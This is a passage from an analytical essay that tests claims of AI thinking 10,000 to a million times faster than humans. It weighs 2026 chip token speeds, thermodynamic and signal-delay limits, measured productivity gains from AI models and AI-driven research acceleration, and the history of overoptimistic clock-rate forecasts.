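| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Not given | 2026 | 981 | Cerebras |
| Cerebras CS-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, undisclosed | Same as standard service | August 2026 | Up to 750 | OpenAI |

All of these are system demonstrations, but only two of the figures come from outsiders, and both of those are for small models.

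### How far this is from the claims

If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would have to write 100,000 tokens per second, and one that thinks a million times faster would have to write 10 million. This comparison uses tokens as a measure of thought, so it overstates the speed of any machine that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work.

| Model | Tokens per second | Speed-up factor over a human | Further gain needed for 10,000-fold | Further gain needed for a million-fold | Gain since 50 per second in 2024 |
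|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 6 | 625 | 320 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 343 | 29 | 2,900 | 69 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 98 | 102 | 10,200 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 750 | 75 | 133 | 13,300 | 15 |

The more modest forecasts already look too cautious about serial speed. Steinhardt expected models to be about 5 times as fast as people by 2030, and Dean projected 50 times by the end of 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 75 times in August 2026, but only in a limited preview. Dean was projecting a very large number of copies running at 50 times human speed, which is much harder to achieve than a limited preview.

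The last column compares the best hardware of 2026 with the 50 tokens per second that Erdil calculated for a model on GPUs in 2024. Standard services for leading models still run at about that speed. GPT-5.6 Sol generates about 54 tokens per second and Grok 4.6 up to 58, while Claude Opus 4.6 generated about 40. These models are much more capable than those of 2024, so their developers seem to have used most of the improvement in hardware to provide better answers and serve more users. The large gains in speed have gone to people who pay extra or accept a small model.

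The speeds of small models also make the claims look closer to being met than they are. HC1 needs to become about six times faster to reach 100,000 tokens per second, which seems achievable with a better chip and speculative decoding. But it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, at reduced quality, and that model is far less capable than the fast minds Bostrom described. The models closest to human ability need to become more than 100 times faster to reach the same speed.

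The number of layers makes this harder. At 16,000 tokens per second, HC1 spends about 2 microseconds on each of its model's 32 layers, even though it has no weights to fetch. At 100,000 tokens per second, it would have 0.3 microseconds per layer. Llama-405B, with 126 layers, would have 0.08 microseconds, less than half the time Davies and colleagues allow for a single exchange between a few chips. A large model could reach that speed only if it needed far fewer sequential steps or produced many tokens in each pass.

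At 10 million tokens per second, even the small model would have only 3 nanoseconds per layer. That is 3 clock cycles at a billion cycles per second, and some processors need 8 cycles for one multiplication. No improvement in memory would make a conventional chip run a model of this design a million times faster than a person if the model still had to go through every layer to write each token.

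## What physics allows: energy, heat and signal delay

A machine that works differently from today's chips might avoid their bottlenecks, but it would still turn electricity into heat, and its signals could not travel faster than light. These constraints apply to any hardware, so they are a good test of claimed speedups like 10,000 times or a million times.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information:

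E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. Under the second law, that uncertainty can't vanish, so it moves to the surroundings as heat.

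Computers erase bits all the time. A circuit that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses information, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum.

*Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (2021) explains that only an infinitely slow process could reach Landauer's limit. In *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time*, Zhen, Egloff and colleagues (2021) derived the minimum extra energy that faster erasure requires. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) reports that very fast erasure releases more heat than theorists had expected.

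Real chips need far more energy than this for reliability and wiring. Frank (2020), a specialist in reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, estimates that thermal noise disturbs a transistor unless its gate, the part that switches it, holds about 2 electronvolts, or about 100 times Landauer's limit. Working circuits need 375 to 600 times those 2 electronvolts, because designers make transistors 10 to 20 times wider than the minimum to speed them up, each output has to drive several other gates, and the wires between them need charging. Frank expects ordinary logic to level off at about 1,000 electronvolts per bit, more than 50,000 times the limit.

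Moving data takes even more energy. *Neuromorphic engineering* reports that loading one byte from off-chip memory takes a thousand times as much energy as an addition. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports a larger gap for 32-bit numbers, with adding two of them taking about 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) and fetching them taking 64,000 times as much.

### Reversible computing

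Landauer's limit applies only to information that a computer erases. A reversible computer would keep enough information at each step to run the calculation backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such a machine could work in theory, and physicists know of no minimum energy for its operations.

In practice, engineers try to build one by charging circuits gently. In an ordinary chip, a switch connects each wire straight to the full voltage, and the rush of current wastes energy. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually and later returns most of the energy to the power supply. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) gives the heat from gradual charging as:

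E<sub>gradual</sub> = (2RC / t) × E<sub>ordinary</sub>

R is the circuit's resistance, and C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt). The time taken to raise the voltage, t, must be much longer than RC. Doubling t halves the heat. *RENESIS* (2026) describes this as trading speed for energy "roughly one for one".

Gradual charging is less useful for a machine built for speed, because it saves less heat the faster the machine runs. Suppose the circuit's RC time constant is 1 picosecond (a trillionth of a second), one step in the brain takes a millisecond, and a machine needs 100 switching operations in sequence to copy that step. At 10,000 times the brain's speed, each operation can take 1 nanosecond, and gradual charging cuts the heat 500-fold. At a million times the brain's speed, each operation can take only 10 picoseconds, and the heat falls only 5-fold.

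Chips have so far fallen well short of such savings. Conventional chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Making only the logic reversible would therefore cut total energy use by a factor of about three at most. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made reversible test chips. Many of these chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

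Lack of money may be part of the reason. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank estimates that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

Superconducting circuits have come closest to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 adder that lost only 24 kT per junction. Including a refrigerator that uses 1,000 watts to remove each watt of heat at 4 kelvin, that comes to about 8 electronvolts per junction, less than a hundredth of Frank's figure for an ordinary bit. The adder is a good demonstration of a component, but it is far from a complete computer.

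### How power rises with speed

For ordinary, irreversible machines, the simplest assumption is that each operation uses the same energy at any speed, so a machine that runs twice as fast needs twice the power. The brain uses about 20 watts. A machine with the same efficiency would need 200 kilowatts to run 10,000 times as fast and 20 megawatts to run a million times as fast. Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* came out, used 21 megawatts.

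The energy per thought stays the same. Twenty watts for a year is 175 kilowatt-hours, which costs $17.50 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine running a million times faster would use $17.5 million of electricity a year, but it would do a million years of thinking in that time.

A less efficient machine needs proportionally more:

| Energy per operation, compared with the brain | Power at brain speed | At 10,000 times | At a million times |
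|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2 watts | 20 kilowatts | 2 megawatts |
| The same | 20 watts | 200 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| 100 times | 2 kilowatts | 20 megawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| 15,000 times | 300 kilowatts | 3 gigawatts | 300 gigawatts |

The last two rows are based on estimates by Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and GPU programmer, in the post *Brain Efficiency* and its comments. In the comments, Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network on GPUs would use about 1 kilowatt per mind, 100 times the 10 watts Cannell gives for the brain. But that assumes 1,000 copies of the mind share the hardware, so that each weight the chips read from memory serves all of them. A mind running alone would need all the energy used for reading. The post calculates that moving 10<sup>15</sup> bits of connection strengths 3 centimetres, from memory to processor, takes about 3,000 joules. Doing that 100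 times per second, to match human speed, takes 300 kilowatts.

A very fast brain-sized machine would therefore need to store its connection strengths where it uses them. The brain does this, and so do Great Sky's chips.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more energy than civilization can supply. That seems too strong if Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the brain is about right. An H100 can do that much arithmetic while drawing only 35 times as much power as the brain, although it can't hold a brain-sized network in its memory.

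Assuming a fixed energy per operation underestimates how much energy the fastest machines would use, because transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. But Cannell calculates that digital circuits could run at around a million cycles per second, 1,000 times the top firing rate of neurons, without exceeding the brain's 0.07 volts.

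### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Yudkowsky's reason is that a nerve fibre has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch before it can fire again. If the figure is right, an ideal machine could do the brain's work on 40 microwatts, or do it a million times faster on 40 watts.

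The figure is easy to check roughly. At Landauer's limit, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures per second. On Carlsmith's estimates, the brain's connections carry 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second, so each signal uses as much energy as 7 million to 700 million erasures at the limit. Yudkowsky's half a million is therefore cautious if each signal does the work of fewer than 14 erasures, but if a signal does much more, the brain could be closer to the limit than he says. The physicist Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). David Wolpert, also a physicist, expects that signals in nerve fibres are far from it too, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

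Cannell replies that Landauer's limit is the wrong benchmark, because a bit with so little energy would be wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts a switch still errs about 1% of the time, and reliable operation takes about 1 electronvolt. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that passing a bit through each tile takes that 1 electronvolt. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 with elaborate error correction.

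The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring. At an average of 10 bits per second, Cannell's model gives about 1 watt for signalling:

10<sup>18</sup> nm × 10 bits/s × 10<sup>−19</sup> J per bit per nm = 1 W

Cannell adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming that each signal needs a multiplication at about 8-bit precision and that analogue parts need around 100,000 charge carriers to do it. The total is within a factor of about ten of what the brain uses. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a finding that communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. This supports Cannell's emphasis on wires but doesn't show that communication has to take that much energy.

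*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of the argument. A reliable bit has to hold a lot of energy, but the machine can recover most of it when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with DaemonicSigil's estimate of about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

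Cannell answered that recovering the energy would require a reversible computer, and that the claim covered only conventional machines. Cannell also agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. This concession was important because it changed the claim from one about physics to one about engineering.

The physicist Steven Byrnes then argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that even ordinary metal wires could waste much less energy. He explains that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is easier. Since the loss rises with the square of the voltage, wires use about (500 / 0.7)<sup>2</sup>, or 500,000, times more energy than they need to. Engineers could avoid this with tiny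 voltage converters or a new kind of low-voltage switch. Laboratories have shown some of these working in principle, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

This also explains why Cannell's model gives roughly the right answer for real chips. A commenter on Cannell's post estimated that a chip's wires have a capacitance of about 0.13 picofarads per millimetre. Charging a millimetre of wire to 1 volt therefore takes 65 femtojoules, close to Cannell's 100. The match depends on the voltage engineers choose and would disappear if they chose a lower one.

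Another critic offered an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable as a counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the calculation. Given a 1-watt signal, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Cannell objects that coaxial cables are far too thick for a chip, and that nanoscale wires still use close to 1 electronvolt per nanometre. The size objection is fair, but the cable shows that the tile model isn't a law for all metal wires. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical".

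Yudkowsky and the critics are right about thermodynamics, but Cannell may still be right that nobody will soon build a conventional machine much more efficient than the brain.

### What efficiency implies for speed

Cannell's own figures allow a very fast machine. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a brain-like computer as efficient as the brain would use about 10 megawatts at a billion cycles per second, a million times the top firing rate of neurons. Cannell concludes that evolution favored a slow brain because a slow machine with a huge memory makes better use of 10 watts than a fast machine with a small one. But an AI company isn't limited to 10 watts. One commenter compared this to flight, where birds are efficient but a plane crosses the Atlantic much sooner because it burns more fuel.

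Cannell also warns that a brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. That is true if the object can only cool by radiating heat, but chips and brains both use a flowing coolant. About 240 litres of water per second, warming by 20 degrees, would carry away 20 megawatts. That is a large flow, but large power stations pump far more.

Cannell's more serious argument is about GPUs. A brain-sized network would need about 1,000 of them just to hold it in memory, and Cannell says that adding more would provide more copies of the mind, not a faster one. This is overstated, because spreading one model over more chips does speed it up, as Steinhardt calculated, until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. That limit prevents very large speedups on GPUs, so Cannell's argument still holds for those.

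### The power-density argument

Some defenders of the 10,000-fold figure start from heat instead of clock rates. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, its power density is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. The brain gives off about 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, so the processor's power density is 100,000 times higher. Counting packaging and cooling makes the processor a centimetre thick and lowers the ratio to 10,000, the figure defenders usually give.

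One argument is that biology keeps the brain's power low, while engineers already know how to supply power 10,000 times as intense and remove the heat. If so, silicon that can run the brain's algorithm at all should have room to run it much faster.

The argument is sound only if silicon spends the extra power on extra operations. A kitchen hotplate also has a much higher power density than a brain. The speed-up is:

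S = D / (e × n)

D is the ratio of power densities, e is how much more energy the machine uses per operation, and n is how many more working parts it packs into the same volume. If D is 10,000 and the machine matches the brain in the other two respects, S is 10,000. If each operation instead uses 100 times as much energy, S is 100.

A designer can regain the speed by spreading the parts out, which lowers n. Power density therefore determines how large a fast machine has to be, and signals take longer to cross a larger machine, but power density doesn't limit speed by itself.

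### How far a signal can travel

The brain times some signals to the millisecond, so a machine a million times faster would have one nanosecond for the same step. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, or 20 through glass fibre. If a signal has to cross the machine within the step, the machine can be no wider than that, and at that width no time is left for computing when the signal arrives.

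The limit depends on which interval in the brain the machine has to match:

| Interval in the brain | Widest machine at 10,000 times | Widest machine at a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond, precise spike timing | 20 metres | 20 centimetres |
| 5 milliseconds, crossing the brain on a fast fibre | 100 metres | 1 metre |
| 10 milliseconds, between spikes of a fast neuron | 200 metres | 2 metres |

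These distances are for glass fibre. A machine running at 10,000 times the brain's speed could fill a large room or even a data hall, but at a million times it can be only about as big as a microwave oven or a wardrobe. Signal delay is therefore a much more serious obstacle to a million-fold speedup, as it was for the kilometre-wide die in Erdil's exchange with the chip engineer.

Cannell points out that the fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, and that signals in a computer travel about the same distance in one clock cycle. A machine the size of a brain could therefore have both steps and signals a million times faster than a brain's, but it is difficult to make one that small.

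Today's chips are far too large. Giving every connection in the brain its own digital multiplier would take about 30 million chips. If each chip covered 10 square centimetres and they were stacked a millimetre apart, they would fill a cube about 3 metres wide, with no space left for cooling. Light in fibre takes 15 nanoseconds to cross that distance. If signals had to cross the whole cube for each millisecond of brain activity, the machine could run at no more than about 65,000 times the brain's speed.

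### Which factors are possible

A brain-sized network can't be sped up a billion-fold if its distant parts have to exchange signals at every step. The machine would have to be less than a third of a millimetre wide and, at the brain's efficiency, shed 20 gigawatts of heat.

A speedup of 10,000 times is well within physical limits. Even a machine 100 times less efficient than the brain would need only 20 megawatts at that speed, and it could be 20 metres wide. Engineers would have to store the connection strengths close to the circuits that use them, because otherwise the power would rise to gigawatts.

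A million-fold speed-up is possible only for a compact machine. A cube 30 centimetres wide that used 20 megawatts would give off about 740 watts per cubic centimetre, almost as much as the processor in the power-density argument, but throughout its volume instead of in one thin layer. If coolant channels took up a quarter of the cube's cross-section, water would have to flow through them at about 11 metres per second, which is difficult but not absurd. If the machine used 100 times the brain's energy per operation, the water would have to flow at over 1,000 metres per second, which rules the design out.

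So a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human would need to be roughly as energy-efficient as the brain, keep its memory next to its circuits, and fit 100 trillion connections into a space not much larger than a microwave oven. No known physical law forbids that combination, but nobody has shown that any hardware can achieve it. An AI that needed fewer steps than a brain, or rarely had to send signals far, could be larger or less efficient and still reach the same speed. An AI that needed more steps would face tighter limits.

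## Whether faster output gets work done faster

A machine that met all these requirements would produce its output faster, but whether anyone finished a job sooner would depend on how good the output was, how long it took to check, and what else the job involved. By the forecasters' rule of thumb, large language models already write at roughly 5 to 100 times the speed of human thought, so researchers can measure how much of that advantage remains when a real job is finished.

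### Is AI always faster at what it can do?

A commenter on Erdil's post about clock rates claimed that whenever engineers have got AI to do a task, the AI has done it "far far faster than humans". If that is a general rule, the first AI that can do scientific research will do it far faster than scientists, even on ordinary hardware.

Erdil replied that the claim is a tautology, because people only say that AI "can" do a task once it does so in a reasonable time. For years, Go programs played no better than strong amateurs. With unlimited time and memory, they could have beaten anyone, since a program that searches every possible continuation eventually finds the best move. But people said that AI couldn't play Go well, not that it was superhuman but slow. If everyone leaves out the tasks that AI does well but slowly, the remaining examples will always make AI look fast.

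Erdil's counterexample was chess in 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By Erdil's figures, the best programs on ordinary computers had Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) of 2,400 to 2,500. *Measuring hardware overhang* puts Kasparov at 2,850. At those ratings, a program would score on average only 7% to 12% of the points against him in games with equal time. Erdil thought such a program could still have matched Kasparov if given far more time per move, so it could do the task, but slowly.

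The other participant answered that extra time used to help people more than programs. In correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move, strong humans studied a few promising lines deeply, while programs spread their effort over an exponentially growing number of positions. This doesn't refute Erdil, who was giving the extra time only to the machine, but it means that no single speed-up factor applies even in chess alone. A program could be much faster than a grandmaster at spotting a short combination and much slower at finding a sound long-term plan.

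Chess programs soon became fast, and their main weakness in 1997 was their software. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program, would play as well as Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer under the time limits of the 1997 match.

Erdil accepted a weaker version of the claim, that the computing power AI needs to match people falls so quickly that AI soon goes from much slower than people to much faster. That seems right for chess but is less certain for future tasks, because part of the past improvement came from chips getting faster. Another participant noted that faster chips alone would have sped up any program from 20 years earlier by several orders of magnitude.

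### Timing experts and models on the same tasks

Researchers can reduce the selection effect by choosing tasks before they know whether AI can do them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, did this by selecting 44 mostly digital occupations that account for a large share of wages in major US industries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their real work into test tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

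The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was 90 times faster, which works out at about 4.5 minutes. That ratio leaves out checking and correction, and experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's on only 39% of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated how long the job would take if an expert reviewed the model's work and did the whole task again whenever it wasn't good enough:

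T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the share of tasks on which its work is good enough, and H is the expert's time without AI. Review took 109 minutes on average, so for GPT-5:

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert finishes only 1.12 times faster than without AI. The result is better if the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough:

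| Model | Model's time per task | Work preferred to the expert's | Speed-up without checking | With one attempt, review and redoing | With repeated attempts and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 minutes | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.2 minutes | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 2.5 minutes | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 minutes | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

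GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it would have made the experts slower.

Faster hardware would barely change these results. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the total time would have fallen from 360 minutes to 355, and the speed-up would have risen from 1.12 to 1.14. If its work had always been good enough, the total time would have been under two hours, and the speed-up would have been 3.6.

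The calculation understates the speed-up in some ways. It counts the model's work as a failure whenever an expert preferred the professional's, even if a client would have accepted either. When other experts examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its entries as bad or catastrophic. If an expert had to redo only those, the total would be about 185 minutes and the speed-up about 2.2. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to review a professional's work.

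The calculation is generous in other ways. The tasks came with full instructions and didn't require talking to anyone, and GPT-5 did worse when given less context. The experts reported their own working times, although other professionals checked them. The calculation also leaves out the damage a disastrous mistake could do, though the experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

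Nobody in this study timed an expert working with a model, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did so in early 2025. It had experienced open-source programmers work on their own tasks, randomly allowing AI on some of them, and compared how long the two sets of tasks took, including any checking and correcting. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. When METR later repeated the trial, programmers tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the new results probably understated the benefit. This selection effect is in the opposite direction from the one Erdil described.

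Models have improved greatly since these tests, so neither the 1.12-fold speed-up nor the slowdown is a good estimate for late 2026. But review time will continue to limit the speed-up. As long as an expert spends 109 minutes checking a job that used to take 404, the work can't get more than 3.7 times faster, however fast and accurate the model is.

### Trading speed for quality

In the GDPval results, better work also took longer. GPT-5 won about three times as often as GPT-4o but took nearly four times as long. The smaller o4-mini finished sooner than o3 and won less often. Giving the same model more time to reason also helped, as did a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, which raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

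This trade-off was part of Erdil's case against measuring thinking by token speed. It is a fair objection to comparing different models by speed alone, but it doesn't apply to comparing one model on two kinds of hardware. Users of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, for instance, get up to 14 times the standard speed without loss of quality.

Users may still choose to use the extra speed for better answers. At the standard 54 tokens per second, the model writes about 3,200 tokens in a minute. At 750 tokens per second, a user could have those tokens in just over 4 seconds, or wait the full minute for an answer based on 14 times as much reasoning. A user who always chose the better answer would wait as long as before, even though the hardware was faster.

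For work like the GDPval tasks, waiting for a better answer usually saves time overall. Running GPT-5 at 14 times the speed would have saved about 4 minutes per task. Using the extra speed to raise the share of acceptable work from 39% to 50% would have saved 44 minutes of rework. Token speed can therefore shorten a job indirectly, by allowing more reasoning and self-checking before a person sees the result. How much it helps depends on how much the extra reasoning improves quality, which varies by task.

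### The part that doesn't speed up

Suppose that 90% of a project is thinking and a machine does that part 1,000 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole project goes 9.9 times faster. A machine that thought a million times faster would raise this only to 10. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for other shares of thinking:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
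|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Whether thinking takes up 90% or 99.9% of a project changes the overall speedup less than twofold if the thinker is ten times faster, but about a hundredfold if the thinker is a million times faster. Very large claims about how much faster work will be finished therefore depend on small delays that most people wouldn't bother to record.

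Drug development has much longer delays. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company announced that the first patient in the drug's Phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval, had received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Very little of that time is spent thinking, because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

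Suppose a similar drug needs three years of research that a machine could do, followed by four years of trials and review. If the machine did the research instantly, the drug would arrive in four years instead of seven, or 1.75 times as fast. Better research might save more time than faster research, since avoiding one failed Phase 3 trial could save a company several years. But the machine would have to predict failures accurately, and a high token speed doesn't show that it can.

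### A century of agent time in four days

Mathematics has almost none of these delays, because a proof needs no patients or laboratory and a computer can check it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 880,000 hours, or 100 years.

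Most of that century comes from throughput. Each agent had at most 88 hours, and so did any chain of reasoning that passed from one agent to another. If the agents wrote 50 tokens per second, five times the forecasters' rate for human thought, the longest possible chain would equal 440 hours of human thinking, or 11 forty-hour weeks. If OpenAI ran them at 750 tokens per second, it would equal about three years of full-time work. Mathematicians had spent far longer than either on the problem, so serial speed alone can't explain the result. The agents must have benefited from working in parallel, from their mathematical ability, or from both.

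The century also doesn't measure how long one agent would have needed, because many of the agents may have repeated each other's work or followed ideas that led nowhere. Amdahl's law applies to parallel work too, with the number of agents in place of the speed-up of each part. If 1% of a job consists of steps that have to happen in order, 10,000 agents can finish it at most about 99 times as fast as one. Adding more agents would hardly help after that, and only faster serial thinking would shorten the 1%.

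The starting point of the 88 hours is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out some of the thinking that led to the proof. The proof is still strong evidence that AI can greatly reduce the time to a major result without exotic hardware, at least where a computer can check the answer.

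### Forty-five times the code and twice the progress

AI research falls between mathematics and drug development, since most of its experiments run on computers but can still take days or weeks. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports on a securities filing in which Anthropic said each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing doesn't specify what counts as a contribution.

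METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, not 45 times as fast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

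The two numbers measure different things, and their baselines also differ slightly. Researchers use code to make progress, but more code doesn't always mean more progress. AI can write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. People also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with when coding took more work. And researchers still have to choose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results.

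A rough calculation shows how a 45-fold increase in code could shrink to a doubling of progress. Suppose coding and everything else contribute equally to a researcher's output, and AI speeds up only the coding. In the Cobb–Douglas model, which economists often use to combine inputs, each input has an exponent equal to its share:

45<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 6.7

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If the computing power for experiments stays the same:

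6.7<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 2.8

Finally, a model's capabilities depend on both software and the computing power used to train it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The 45-fold increase in code and the twofold increase in progress could therefore both be correct. The close match is partly luck, because the exponents are guesses and the calculation treats every line of code as equally useful.

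Cotra works backwards from the doubling and concludes that it may now require AI to make Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, partly because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra compares this to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, of about 12 times. But the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up, so the staff's impressions are weak support for a figure that otherwise depends on a simple model.

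AI's share of the doubling is also uncertain. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, which would itself have sped up progress. This seems plausible, and it means that the slow part of AI research can shrink, whereas Amdahl's law treats it as fixed. An AI company can shorten the queue for experiments by buying more chips, but a drug company can't make patients in a trial respond sooner by spending more.

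## How earlier promises of much faster hardware turned out

Every few years, someone promises a new kind of chip that will be many times faster than existing ones, as Great Sky does now. Some of these promises are old enough to check. The best-documented ones can serve as a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate for a new one.

### The clock rates that never arrived

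Until the early 2000s, chipmakers expected clock rates to keep climbing. Their joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, had a good record. According to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, the 1999 edition's forecast for 2002 was 2.5 billion cycles per second. Intel sold a processor running at 3 billion that year.

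The 2001 edition forecast that the fastest processors would run at 11.5 billion cycles per second in 2010, 19.3 billion in 2013 and 28.8 billion in 2016 (Kahng, 2002). *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written by other engineers when the fastest processors ran at just over 3 billion, similarly predicted 10 billion within five years.

Processors never reached the clock rates that the industry had forecast. IBM's zEC12, the fastest on sale in 2012, ran at 5.5 billion cycles per second. The wafer in Cerebras's CS-4, launched in 2026, runs at about 2.8 billion, a tenth of the rate forecast for 2016.

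The obstacle was heat. For each square centimetre of chip, the power that switching turns into heat is roughly proportional to:

P = N × C × V<sup>2</sup> × f

N is the number of transistors, C is the capacitance each one has to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. When engineers shrank transistors to 0.7 times their former width, twice as many fitted in the same area. Each had 0.7 times the capacitance and could switch about 1.4 times as fast. As long as engineers could also cut the voltage to 0.7 times its old value, the heat stayed the same:

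2 × 0.7 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 1.4 ≈ 1

By the mid-2000s, chipmakers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors built for lower voltages leak too much current when they are off. With the voltage fixed, shrinking the transistors by the same proportion as before doubles the heat. Chipmakers therefore held clock rates down and used the extra transistors to put several processors side by side, which lets a chip do more work at once but does not speed up steps that must run one after another.

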